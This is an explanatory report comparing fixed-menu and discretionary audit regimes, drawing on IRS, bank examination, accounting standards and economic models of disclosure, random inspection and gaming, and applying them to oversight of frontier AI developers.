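# Fixed Audit Requests and Open Investigative Powers in AI Oversight

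## The steps of an audit and who controls each one

In an audit, a qualified party examines an organisation's records, activities and claims so that other people can rely on them. Accountants audit company accounts, tax offices audit returns and bank supervisors examine banks. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to face audits too, some by specialists they invite and some by governments. In this report, the regulated party is the taxpayer, bank, plant or AI developer under examination, and the overseer is whoever examines it.

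The regulated party usually holds most of the evidence, so someone has to decide what it must hand over. In a fixed-menu regime, the regulated party, an agreement with it, or a published rule determines before the audit which evidence the overseer can request. In a discretionary regime, the overseer decides during the inquiry what to request, from whom, and when, within legal limits.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) conducts some tax audits by letter, asking about certain items on a return, but it may add more years once it finds a substantial error. Every US bank files a standard quarterly financial report, and government examiners may also look into anything else the bank does. The testing organisation METR had seven questions in scope for its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) at OpenAI, and OpenAI defined the dates. By contrast,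 the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, has the legal power under the Act to demand documents.

### What an AI developer holds

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at one year behind the state of the art. The core of a model is its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or alter the model. The training data is the text and other material the model learned from.

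Besides the products it sells, a developer has internal models. Some are unreleased, and others are versions of released models without the usual safeguards, which show what the models could do if those safeguards failed. Many models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks on computers with little supervision. The developer can keep transcripts of what they did, often including the reasoning the model wrote down along the way.

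The developer also has the results of its safety tests, including any it chose not to publish, and records of its computing use, which an overseer might use to spot an undisclosed training run. Minutes and emails show who decided what. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) gives the example of an auditor who can use unredacted minutes of the board and its risk committee to determine whether the company deployed a model despite recorded, unresolved safety concerns. The staff also know a good deal that was never written down.

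The access level is how much of this an auditor can reach. With black-box access, the auditor sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, much as a customer does. Gray-box access adds some internal information, such as the model's written reasoning or the raw scores behind its choice of words. White-box access includes the weights, the design, the training data and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it runs. Access to staff is separate, so an auditor could have the weights but be unable to interview anyone.

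### Seven steps

The table divides an audit into seven steps and shows who decides at each.

| Step | Fixed-menu regime | Discretionary regime |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The regulated party, an agreement or a rule, before the audit | The overseer, within its legal mandate |
| Request | The list; the overseer only sends it | The overseer, as the inquiry goes on |
| Selection | The regulated party, or a method on the list | The overseer |
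| Production of the evidence | The regulated party | The regulated party, unless the overseer can enter and copy |
| Verification | The overseer, with the checks on the list | The overseer, with any lawful check |
| Follow-up | Nobody alone; it takes new terms or a new rule | The overseer |
| Consequence | The agreement or rule, or the readers of the report | The overseer or a court, subject to appeal |

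*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) sets out another way to divide an audit, a seven-stage model by Ojewale and colleagues. It begins with "harms discovery", which includes finding out that there is an AI system to examine. That is trivial for a bank but may not be for a company with unreleased models.

Scope means the questions, period, systems and records that an audit may cover, and it limits every later step. If the scope is one released model, the overseer cannot examine an internal model, however many questions it asks about the released one. Scope can also change during an audit. The IRS generally audits returns from the last three years. If it finds a substantial error, it may add earlier years, but it usually goes back no more than six.

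A request identifies particular evidence within the scope. IRS examiners make their requests in writing and specify the documents. When requests come from a fixed menu, the regulated party learns nothing new from them, because it could have found them on the list beforehand.

Selection is the choice of which records or cases within the scope the overseer examines. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for auditors of US listed companies, and its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, lets them examine every item, pick specific items because these look suspicious or large, or draw a sample. Auditors who pick specific items cannot project the results onto the rest. If an overseer asks an AI developer for "twenty incident reports," the developer chooses which twenty, unless the overseer first obtains the full index and names the ones it wants.

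At the production step, the regulated party finds the evidence and hands it over. The two regimes differ least here, because even an overseer with wide powers mostly receives what that party's staff retrieved. Failing to produce evidence can still hurt the regulated party. If a taxpayer does not reply by the due date, the IRS completes the audit and sends a report with its proposed changes. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

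Verification is the check that the evidence is true and complete. The PCAOB ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above the company's own, evidence the auditor obtained directly above evidence obtained through others, and originals above copies. An outside record, meaning evidence held by someone the regulated party does not control, therefore ranks high. Examples are an employer's wage report and a custodian's account statement. Statements from the company's staff are never enough by themselves to show that a safeguard in its accounting works. Watching staff at work is not conclusive either, since people may do a job differently when observed. The board does not expect auditors to be experts in forged documents, but they must change their plans when a document looks altered.

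Follow-up means investigating what the evidence reveals. Under AS 1105, an auditor who finds two sources in conflict must do whatever is necessary to resolve the conflict, then work out what it means for the rest of the audit. Accountants also sell a service without this step, called an agreed-upon procedures engagement. The External Reporting Board's *ISRS (NZ) 4400* (2021) governs it in New Zealand. The accountant performs the procedures agreed with the client and reports the factual results. To change a procedure during the engagement, the accountant must agree new terms with the client.

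The last step is the consequence, which includes the report, any penalty, and a check that problems were fixed. An IRS audit ends with no change, with changes the taxpayer accepts, or with changes the taxpayer disputes. Some overseers of AI can't impose penalties and have to rely on publicity instead. The model in *Can AI be Accountable?* ends this way, with "audit advocacy", in which auditors inform an audience that may be able to bring about change.

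*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a longer closing process for audits inside AI companies. The people who attended the audit meeting see a draft and can ask for corrections, and a review board rules on appeals. Restrictions generally stay in force in the meantime. Once the owner reports that the fault is fixed, the auditors return only to verify the repair. Penalties rise with the severity of the failure and with other recent failures in the same unit.

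### What "fixed" can mean

People call an audit fixed for three reasons, which need not coincide.

The regulated party may have drawn up the list, alone or with the overseer. Agreed-upon procedures come close to this, although the client need not be the party under examination. A lender, for example, might hire the accountant to look at a borrower. The client acknowledges that the procedures suit the purpose, while the accountant makes no representation about their suitability and gives no opinion. The report must state that additional procedures might have revealed other matters, and the External Reporting Board states that the engagement is not an audit. Brundage and colleagues observe that in AI, outsiders typically get non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

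A rule-maker can also set the list. In a roadworthiness test, for example, regulations specify that the brakes, lights and tyres must be checked. The car's owner knows in advance what will be checked, but neither the owner nor the mechanic has a say in what is on the list.

Finally, an overseer may publish what it tends to ask for. The IRS publishes a list of records that it may request, along with the technique guides that its examiners use. For employee benefit plans, its *EP Examination Process Guide* includes sample document requests, with a note that individual cases may warrant individual topics. A company can prepare for the samples, but the examiner can still ask for something else. Conversely, a rule-maker could bind inspectors to a checklist but keep it confidential, so that the inspectors would have no freedom and the regulated party still would not know what to prepare.

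### Whom, what and when

An overseer can also have discretion over some parts of an audit but not others. Under the US statute on bank examinations, available on govinfo, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, can't choose which ones to examine, because examiners must visit them all. The Comptroller does decide how often the examinations are necessary. Their content is also open, since an examiner may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and put people under oath.

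The IRS, by contrast, chooses whom to audit. It selects some returns at random or with a statistical formula that compares them with norms for similar returns, and others because they belong to business partners or investors of a taxpayer already under audit. In a for-cause inquiry, which an overseer opens because of a lead such as an incident, a tip or an anomaly, the overseer has discretion over both whom to examine and when.

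Accounting firms have clients, so they do not pick targets in this way. They can still choose what to test and when, and the PCAOB wants those choices to be unpredictable. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 13* (2010), now in force in amended form as AS 2301, suggests that auditors vary their timing, test items that would normally be too small to attract attention, do some work unannounced, and change locations from year to year.

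The national bodies that audit governments make the broadest claim to discretion, through their international organisation, INTOSAI. Its *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), first endorsed in 2007, calls for audit bodies to have "full discretion" and unrestricted access to information. It says neither the legislature nor the executive should direct them in choosing subjects or in planning, conducting, reporting and following up audits. INTOSAI concedes in the preamble that no audit body meets all of the declaration's provisions.

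Even when the law grants a power, the overseer may not use it. The IRS can issue a summons when a large business declines to answer a document request, but slides by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery (2021) show that it first sends a delinquency notice and then a pre-summons letter. A dispute may end at either stage because the company or the examiner gives in, and the examiner's legal power is the same in both cases. The reputation of bank examiners has varied in a similar way. In *Banker's Thumb*, Conti-Brown and Vanatta contrast the "icy and swift" examiner of an O. Henry story with the modern reputation of examiners as people who, if they had any part in the 2008 crisis, had helped banks take risks. An overseer with a fixed list of permitted requests may also leave some unused, for example by asking for only three of the twenty documents it has a right to see.

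### Gaming

Gaming means changing what the overseer sees without changing real conduct to match. If a hospital under pressure over waiting times hires more nurses and the waits get shorter, that is not gaming. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a paper on targets in English health care, points out that government by targets assumes a part can stand for the whole. Gaming exploits that assumption by changing only the part that is measured.

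Its two main forms are displacement and falsification. Displacement moves a fault to a place where the overseer will not look. *Notes on Targeting* (2023) describes this in emergency department waiting times. The clock starts when a patient passes a certain point, so patients sit in ambulances outside it. They wait just as long, but the figures leave out their time in the ambulance.

Falsification makes the examined evidence itself untrue. At the same hospital, a clerk might record a three-hour wait for a patient who waited five. An AI developer could in principle do either, by running a risky experiment on an internal model outside the audit's scope or by deleting lines from a transcript before handing it over.

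Displacement relies on the limits of scope, request and selection. Falsification mostly happens before or during production, and verification has to catch it. An inspector who suspects the clerk of falsifying a patient's wait needs a second source for that wait, perhaps the patient's own account. A second source would not help with the ambulances, because every entry in the hospital's log is true; the inspector would have to go outside and look.

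## How companies respond to requests they can predict

A company can prepare best for an audit when it knows what the overseer will see, either because the company chooses the evidence itself or because the overseer chooses it by a rule the company can read beforehand. Economists have modelled both situations since the early 1980s, mostly for salesmen, drivers and students, and much of their reasoning also applies to audits.

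### Evidence the company selects

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that a company free to choose its evidence can't succeed by hiding the bad from a sceptical reader. He imagined a seller with a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number, and the buyers know that he knows. The seller can be vague or silent, but he can't lie. Suppose he says the box holds at least six apples. If it held seven, he could have said "at least seven" and charged more, so the buyers conclude that it holds exactly six. If he says nothing, they conclude that it is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that fits his words, he does best by stating the true number.

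Economists call this unravelling. A seller whose box holds 100 apples discloses the number. The fullest box among the silent sellers then holds 99, so its seller discloses too, and so on down. Grossman chose conditions that favour concealment, with a single seller whom the buyers have never met and will never meet again. But he also assumed that anyone can count the apples afterwards for free. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* adds the condition that antifraud statutes must be strong enough to stop sellers from making false statements.

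Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result and had regulators in mind as well as shoppers. In his "persuasion game", an interested party such as a regulated firm holds several pieces of data and tries to sway a decision-maker such as a regulator. The firm may conceal any item but can't misreport it. Every firm could submit a full report, so none will choose a report that leaves the regulator with a lower opinion of it than the full report would. The regulator therefore underrates no firm. A regulator who understands how firms behave is right on average, so it can't overrate some firms without underrating others. This means it overrates none either, and each firm's report must reveal everything relevant to the decision.

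Milgrom acknowledged that this requires the regulator to be able to verify each reported item and also the statement "I have reported everything I know." In an audit, the statement is usually harder to verify.

He also considered a regulator that can review only a few items. The firm then shows its most favourable ones, and the regulator assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst item shown. Suppose an AI developer ran 20 safety tests, each scored independently from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. It shows the best five scores: 76, 81, 86, 90 and 95. Their average is about 86. An overseer who knows that there were 20 tests infers that the other 15 scored between 0 and 76, averaging about 38, and estimates the average of all 20 at about 50. If the developer had run only five tests, the overall average would be about 86. The overseer may be unable to tell from the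 five documents which average is correct, because none of them has to include the number of tests.

Milgrom suggested treating the number of items as random and unverifiable, but did not pursue the idea. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One of his explanations is that investors don't know whether the manager has such information. A manager with bad news can then keep quiet and look like one with no news.

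A small calculation shows how far this goes. Let *p* be the chance that a developer has run a certain safety test, and let the score, if there is one, fall anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal likelihood. When the overseer hears nothing, it has to average over developers that never ran the test, whose expected score is 50, and developers that are hiding a poor result. A developer discloses any score above the value the overseer places on silence. The cutoff *t* therefore solves

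*pt*²/200 + (1 − *p*)*t* = 50(1 − *p*).

If the test exists half the time, the cutoff is about 41, and the company hides every score below that even though the overseer fully understands its strategy. If the test exists 90% of the time, the cutoff falls to 24, and at 99% it falls to 9. When the overseer is certain the test exists, the cutoff is zero, as in Grossman's market.

A complete register of the tests a company has started could therefore reveal more bad news than another request for it. But requiring companies to publish every result may discourage testing. A company gains nothing on average from a test whose result it must publish, since good scores raise the overseer's opinion as much as bad scores lower it. It has more reason to run the test if it can hide a bad result.

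### One check, and who chooses it

An overseer can also choose for itself what to verify. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, studied a listener who hears a claim about two facts and has time to check only one. For example, an employer may want to hire a worker who did well in two previous jobs, but can interview only one of the former employers. The worker will always claim to be qualified. The employer could choose which one to call at random or let the worker choose.

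Whether the employer should check a random job or let the worker name the job depends on what the employer wants to know. Suppose performance in each of two jobs is a number between 0 and 1, all values are equally likely, and the employer wants workers whose two numbers add up to at least 1. Half the applicants are unqualified. An unqualified applicant can tell the truth about one job and inflate the other. A call about one job, picked at random, catches this half the time, so the employer makes the wrong decision in a quarter of all cases. If the employer instead lets the worker name one job and hires only when performance in that job was at least 2/3, the error rate falls to a sixth. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better.

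Random checking is better in some other cases. Suppose a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one. If each witness could have given any of ten versions of events, with all 100 combinations equally likely, a random check leads to an expected 5 wrong decisions per 100, compared with 9 under the best rule without randomness. Letting the lawyer point to a witness doesn't help, because one witness's account gives the judge no information about whether the two agree.

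In an example closer to an audit, a company should pass if at least two of its three safeguards work. Each safeguard has a 50% chance of working, and the overseer can test only one. Under the best rule, the company names two safeguards and the overseer tests one of them at random. This rule gives the wrong answer in 3 cases out of 16, compared with 4 out of 16 for the best rule without randomness.

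None of these rules eliminates error. If a company with two working safeguards passes after a test of the first, a company with only the first working could have made the same claim and passed too. Glazer and Rubinstein show that the probabilities of error for three companies, one with both safeguards working, one with only the first and one with only the second, always add up to at least 1.

When there are two facts, asking a company for its strongest item can be the best rule if, roughly, a strong item makes up for a weak one. This partially defends letting the regulated party select evidence. The same request works poorly when the overseer wants to know whether two records agree. These cases all assume that the facts are already settled and the overseer only has to sort good companies from bad, but most audits are also supposed to change what companies do.

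### Published lists and random checks

Suppose a company has 20 places where a fault can occur, and each currently has one. Repairing a fault costs 1. The inspector has time to check five places, and each fault found costs the company *F*. The company bases its decisions only on expected costs.

If the inspector publishes the list of five places, the company repairs those five once *F* exceeds 1 but leaves the other 15 alone whatever the fine. If the inspector draws five places at random, each place has a 1 in 4 chance of being checked, so an unrepaired fault costs *F*/4 on average. The company then repairs all 20 places if *F* is above 4 and none if it is below.

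| Cost of each fault found | Repairs with a published list | Repairs with random checks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1 and 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Above 4 | 5 | 20 |

In the middle row, where the fine is 3, the random inspector finds five faults and the company pays 15. Repairing everything would cost 20, so the company repairs nothing, whereas a published list would have led it to make five repairs. Extra checks can make up for a small fine. With *n* random checks, the company repairs everything once the fine *F* exceeds 20/*n*, so at a fine of 3 the inspector would need seven checks.

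Lazear (2006) made this argument about police and drivers in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*. Police can stop speeding on the whole road by hiding, rather than only at the places they announce, provided the expected fine is large enough. He applied the same reasoning to the complaint that high-stakes exams make teachers ignore whatever is not on the exam. He concluded that schools should announce exactly what the exam covers for students who find learning difficult, but that more able students learn more when the requirements are vaguer.

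Repair costs also affect how companies respond. At a fine of 3, a company that can repair each fault for 0.5 will fix all 20 places under random checks, while one that pays 1 per repair will fix none. Random checks therefore suit companies with low repair costs, and a weak or overstretched company may do more in response to a short, clear list. An inspector can also publish part of the list and draw the rest at random.

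Police crackdowns concentrate enforcement in a similar way. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional periods of especially heavy surveillance. Officers spread evenly over the year may be too few on any given day to deter anyone.

The 20 places can also stand for 20 weeks. If the inspector announces visits for five of them, the company complies in those five. If the visits are unannounced and the fine is high enough, it complies in all 20. Counting places or weeks gives each one equal weight, which is often wrong. A list that names the five most dangerous places could be worth more than five random repairs, and perhaps more than ten.

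Random selection also loses its effect if the company learns the result of the draw too early. If an inspector draws five places on Monday and looks at them on Friday, the company can repair those five in between, just as it could if the list had been published. Requests for documents usually leave such a gap. An AI developer that has two weeks to produce twenty named transcripts can't change what its models did months ago, but it has time to alter the transcripts.

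### Vague criteria

An overseer can keep companies uncertain about both where it will check and how much weight it will give to different results. Jeremy Bentham recommended this kind of uncertainty for civil service exams in 1830, arguing that candidates who can't tell which part of the subject will come up must learn all of it. Bevan and Hood also drew on the example of unseen exams in a 2004 article that proposed more randomness in how the English health service assesses hospitals.

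*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) uses the ranking of US law schools as an example of a transparent policy. The magazine that compiles the ranking published its formula. Some schools cut their full-time intake to raise their students' median test score, or created jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment figure.

Ederer and colleagues model a worker who has two tasks and finds one of them easier. The employer wants effort on both but doesn't know which one the worker prefers. If the employer publishes how much each task counts toward pay, the worker puts all their effort into the easier task unless the weights exactly offset the difference in difficulty. If the employer instead lets workers choose between two pay schemes, a scheme that pays extra for task 1, to tempt workers who dislike it, is even more attractive to workers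 who like it. They prove that when pay rises in proportion to measured results, no menu of published schemes gets both types of worker to work on both tasks.

Now let the employer announce that it will pay for only one of the tasks and toss a coin, after the work is done, to decide which. A worker who neglected one task might earn very little. If the worker is risk-averse, meaning willing to give up some average income for a steadier one, it will insure itself by spreading its effort. When it works on both tasks, the gap between them is

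gap = ln(*λ*) / (*rβ*),

where *λ* is how many times costlier the disliked task is, *β* is the rate of pay and *r* measures the worker's dislike of risk. If *r* doubles, the gap halves. As *r* falls towards zero, the gap grows until the worker drops the harder task altogether.

Vague criteria therefore require the employer to pay the worker more for bearing the risk. Ederer and colleagues find that published weights are better if the employer knows which task is easier, if the worker doesn't mind risk much, or if the employer doesn't much need the worker to balance the tasks. Vague criteria are better when none of those conditions holds and the disliked task is only slightly harder, or when the worker is very risk-averse and the worker's results can be measured accurately.

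Random checks on the 20 places could work without risk aversion because repairing one place did not make the next more expensive. In the two-task model, however, the tasks compete for the same effort. A large frontier developer that can absorb one bad result is probably nearly indifferent to risk, and if its safety teams compete for the same staff, vague criteria may do little to balance their work. The same doubt applies to bank supervisors' practice of keeping their stress-test models secret.

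Ederer and colleagues also considered an employer in this model who sees both results before deciding which task to reward more. The more the worker favours one task, the less likely that task is to earn the higher rate. The worker leaves a smaller gap between the two tasks and bears less risk than under the coin toss, and the employer does at least as well. An overseer who reads the evidence before deciding what to examine in depth has a similar advantage, provided it then examines the weak area.

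### The inspector who expects compliance

Random inspection can lead to more repairs than a published list, but a budget cut can end them all. The 20-place example assumed that the inspector always makes five checks. At a fine of 5, random checks lead the company to repair everything, so the inspector finds nothing year after year, and somebody will eventually question the need for inspections. If the inspector cuts back to three checks, an unrepaired fault costs the company only 0.75 on average, so it repairs nothing. With a published list, the same cut would reduce repairs from five to three.

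A game with a single place to inspect shows the difficulty more exactly. A check costs the inspector 0.5, and finding a fault is worth 2 to the inspector. A repair still costs the company 1, and the fine is still 5. If the company always repaired, the inspector would never check, and the company would then stop repairing. In the only equilibrium, both act unpredictably. The company leaves the fault in place a quarter of the time, so the expected reward from a check equals its cost. The inspector checks a fifth of the time, so the expected fine for leaving the fault equals the cost of repairing it. Doubling the fine to 10 halves how often the inspector checks, but the company still leaves the fault in place a quarter of the time, because that share depends only on the inspector's costs and rewards.

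An inspector who could make a binding promise to check slightly more than a fifth of the time would get a repair every time. Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, worked out what contract to write when the auditor can't make that promise. The contract has to give the other party a reason to comply and the auditor a reason to audit. The auditor has to trade efficiency against noncompliance, and audits more often than it would if it could commit.

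Economists have proposed several substitutes for a binding promise about audits. In *Delegation as Commitment*, Mookherjee (1989) proposes that the government hand its tax audit policy to a manager, with a simple reward based on totals that anyone can observe. This achieves the same welfare as a fully binding promise. The government can't achieve it by keeping control of the audits and promising to meet the same totals itself. *Mediated audits* (Pollrich 2017) adds a mediator between the company and the auditor. The company reports to the mediator, who picks a contract partly at random. The auditor sees the contract but not the report, so it never learns enough from the report to be sure that an audit would be pointless.

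A law can also remove the choice of whether to inspect. US examiners, for example, must visit every national bank, including the ones they trust. A published list can have a similar effect, because outsiders can see whether the inspector checked the five places it named. They would find it harder to tell whether an inspector with an open mandate had stopped looking.

An auditor who might collude with the company makes the problem worse. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) show in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment* that such an auditor can be useless if its independence is fairly easy to compromise, and that even very stiff penalties for fraud don't make the audit worthwhile. They use this result to argue for independent external auditors.

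The difficulty is smaller when the overseer only sorts good companies from bad. Glazer and Rubinstein found that the listener doesn't have to promise to follow their best rule, because after hearing the claim the listener has no reason to depart from it. But in their model the check is free and can't change the facts, so the result doesn't cover an inspector who pays for every visit and whose visits are the reason companies behave well.

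### Moved faults and faked repairs

So far the company could only repair a fault or leave it. Gaming gives it other options.

The first response is displacement, which means moving a fault instead of repairing it. Suppose each move costs the company 0.3. With a published list, the company moves the five faults to unlisted places for 1.5 instead of repairing them for 5, and it repairs nothing, however high the fine. Under random checks, moving a fault gains the company nothing because the fault is just as likely to be checked in its new place, so a fine above 4 still leads to 20 repairs.

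Now let the company fake a repair for 0.2, and suppose first that a check never catches a fake. Faking all 20 places costs 4, while repairing them costs 20. Random selection then produces no real repairs, whatever the fine. If *F* is below 0.8, the company does nothing. If *F* is higher, the company fakes all 20 repairs, so every place the inspector might choose looks repaired. The published list also produces no real repairs, because the company can fake the five places on it for a total of 1.

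Now give each check a chance *q* of exposing a fake, and let an exposed fake cost *F*, the same as an open fault. Under random checks, the company expects to pay the following for each place:

- 1 for a real repair
- *F*/4 for leaving the fault
- 0.2 + *qF*/4 for a fake

A real repair is cheapest when *F* is greater than both 4 and 3.2/*q*. If the list is published, *F* only has to be greater than both 1 and 0.8/*q* for the five listed places.

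| Chance that a check exposes a fake | Fine needed for 20 real repairs, random checks | Fine needed for 5 real repairs, published list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No fine is enough | No fine is enough |
| 0.1 | 32 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 or more | 4 | 1 |

With a fine of 5, random checks lead the company to make 20 repairs if it can't fake them. If it can fake repairs and a check exposes only half the fakes, the same fine leads it to fake 20 repairs. The published list still leads to five real repairs, as long as the company can't move the faults.

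Overseers need both unpredictable requests, which counter displacement, and verification, which counters falsification. An overseer that can request anything but can't test what it receives will get convincing fakes wherever it looks. With excellent tests but a published list of five places to check, it will learn the truth about only those five.

A law can penalise fakes more heavily than honest faults, which spares an honest company a ruinous fine for a fault it missed. If a check exposes only one fake in ten and the penalty for an ordinary fault is 5, the company will make real repairs when the penalty for an exposed fake is more than 32.

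The inspector can also make fewer but more thorough checks. At a fine of 10, the company fakes 20 repairs if the inspector makes five quick checks that each have a 20% chance of exposing a fake, but does 20 real repairs if the inspector makes three thorough checks that each have an 80% chance. An outside record, such as an independent parts supplier's invoices, also raises *q*, because the company would have to get the supplier to lie as well.

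## Checking a taxpayer's answers against outside records

Employees report almost all of their wages to the tax office, though few of them ever meet an auditor. Their employers report the same wages separately, so a false figure would not match the employer's report. People who work for themselves usually have nobody else reporting their income, and they leave out a large share of it.

### How the IRS checks a return

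In the United States, employers report wages on Form W-2, and banks and other payers report what they paid on versions of Form 1099. The IRS received about 4.5 billion of these "information returns" in fiscal year 2025, according to the *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025*. Its Automated Underreporter Program compares them with tax returns, and the IRS contacts taxpayers whose figures don't match. If someone doesn't file a return, the IRS can sometimes prepare one from the forms and assess tax on it.

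Few checks are more predictable than comparing an employee's reported wages with the W-2. Employees get a copy of the form, so they know exactly which figure the IRS holds. This doesn't help them cheat, because they can't change the copy their employer files. Publishing a list of checks does little harm when an outsider has a record of every item on it and the taxpayer has little income that the list doesn't cover.

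Audits have to cover what outside records can't verify. According to the IRS's *Compliance presence*, the agency closed 987,460 matching cases in fiscal year 2025 and assessed $5.9 billion in additional tax, or about $6,000 a case. It closed about half as many audits, 497,621, but examiners recommended $26.8 billion in additional tax, or about $54,000 an audit, which taxpayers can still dispute.

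The IRS selects returns by formula, by random draw and through links to other audited taxpayers. Its area offices can also pick returns through local compliance projects, which need approval from higher management and might target a market segment or tax preparers. Audit rates vary widely by income and type of return. For tax year 2021, the IRS examined 0.3% of all individual returns, 6.6% of those with income of $10 million or more, and about 0.1% of partnership returns.

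Most IRS audits take place by mail (70.8% in fiscal year 2017, according to the agency's *Enforcement Examinations*). Because the letter names the items under review, a mail audit works much like a fixed list of requests while it lasts. A taxpayer who receives a letter about charitable donations can look for the receipts, and an examiner who reads only those receipts will learn nothing about unreported rental income.

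In a field audit, the examiner visits the taxpayer's home or business, or the accountant's office, to hold interviews and read the books. The examiner asks for records on a form called an information document request. The tax preparation company H&R Block warns in *IRS audits* that the first such request shows what interests the IRS but that office and field audits "often expand to other issues". If the taxpayer refuses, the IRS can issue a summons, within legal limits. It can also summon records from third parties such as banks. In 2025, field audits accounted for $19.1 billion of the additional tax from audits, more than two-thirds of the total.

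Field audits also depend on staff. According to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026), the Treasury's inspector general for tax found that the IRS lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. The IRS started about 30% fewer audits of individuals. Its division for small businesses and the self-employed, whose income is often the hardest to match, paused new examinations from March 2025 to the end of September, although its examiners' legal powers had not changed.

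### Misreporting with and without outside records

The IRS calls the extent of outside reporting "visibility" and publishes misreporting rates for different levels of it. The most recent rates in the table come from the IRS publication with projections for tax years 2017 to 2019. For the middle category, the table uses an older IRS estimate for 2011 to 2013, cited in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025).

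| What outsiders report | Examples | Share of income misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everything, and they withhold tax | Wages and salaries | 1% |
| Nearly everything, without withholding | Interest, dividends | 6% |
| Some | Partnership income, capital gains | 17% (older estimate) |
| Little or nothing | Sole proprietors' profits, rents | 55% |

The IRS estimates these rates from random audits, adding an allowance for what the auditors missed. The table compares different kinds of income, so outside reporting may not explain the whole difference in rates. Withholding also matters, and people who want to hide income may choose to work for themselves.

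A Danish experiment measured the difference with one set of thorough audits. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports on a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority audited a random half of them and deliberately did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

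*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* reports that auditors found people had evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that third parties reported and on 37% of the income they reported themselves. Third parties reported about 95% of all income. By a rough calculation from these figures, people evaded tax on about 2% of all income, and nearly nine-tenths of that evasion was in the 5% that no third party reported. The economists conclude that Danes comply mainly because they have little opportunity to cheat, and less because of moral reluctance.

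A narrow request can't explain the 37%, because these audits were thorough. The auditors evidently had enough time and skill to find much of the hidden income without an outside record. The tax authority lacked a cheap way to find it on everyone's return, and most people don't get a thorough audit.

The experiment randomised audits and letters, but not outside reporting, so the comparison between the two kinds of income has the same weakness as the American table. But the letters raised self-reported income, and raised it more when they stated a higher chance of an audit. Kleven and colleagues found that having been audited the year before also raised it substantially. People who reported their own income were therefore responding to the risk of detection, as the companies in the 20-place example did. The 0.3% figure can still miss wages that an employer pays in cash, because if neither side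 reports them, the two records agree even though both are wrong.

### Firms that learned which figure the tax office held

Firms pay tax on profit, which is revenue minus costs, and a tax authority may have outside records for only one of the two. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied what firms in Ecuador did when the tax authority could check their revenue but not most of their costs.

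The authority could estimate a firm's sales from several sources. Client firms had to list how much they bought from each supplier in order to deduct those purchases from their own value added tax. Card companies, customs and banks supplied more data. The total was a minimum, because it left out most cash sales to consumers. Even so, 24% of corporate tax returns showed revenue below it.

In 2011 and 2012, the authority emailed almost 8,000 notices to firms with such gaps and asked them to amend returns for 2008, 2009 or 2010. Those years were over, so a firm could change only its paperwork. In each round, between 11% and 19% of the firms amended their returns. Some emails never arrived, but most firms seem to have ignored the request. The authority had to deliver a written notice by hand before it could prosecute a firm for not amending, but it had used email because hand delivery cost too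 much.

The notices for 2009 and 2010 stated the authority's revenue figure, and more than a third of the firms that amended their returns copied it exactly. On average, firms that raised their reported revenue added 93 cents for each dollar of the gap between the authority's figure and their own. The notices for 2008 mentioned a gap but gave no figure. In that round, firms added only 36 cents per dollar, which suggests that they underestimated what the authority knew. The authority also selected firms somewhat differently for 2008, so the notices may not explain the entire difference.

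In all three rounds, firms raised their reported costs by an average of 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue, so they owed little extra tax. In a specimen notice in the paper, the firm had declared revenue of $190,500 and the authority had calculated $255,300, a gap of $64,800. If the firm responded like the average one, it would add about $60,300 of revenue and $57,900 of costs, raising its taxable profit by $2,400 and its tax by about $500. If it had closed the whole gap and left its costs alone, it would have owed about $13,800 more.

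Some of the added costs may have been real. Carrillo and colleagues found some signs that firms understate costs as well as revenue. Costs were below what outsiders had reported on 26% of all returns, but on only 5% of those from firms that owed tax. In their model, firms do this to look small, because the authority picks audits partly by the ratio of profit to revenue. A firm with $100 of profit attracts less suspicion if it reports revenue of $1,000 rather than $1 million. But several other findings are hard to explain as honest correction. Of the notified firms, 28% had originally reported no revenue. The profit rate on the amended part of a return was unrelated to the firm's earlier profit rate, and firms most often put the new costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which the authority would struggle to check. The economists can't rule out every innocent explanation, but conclude that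 at least some of the costs were probably fake.

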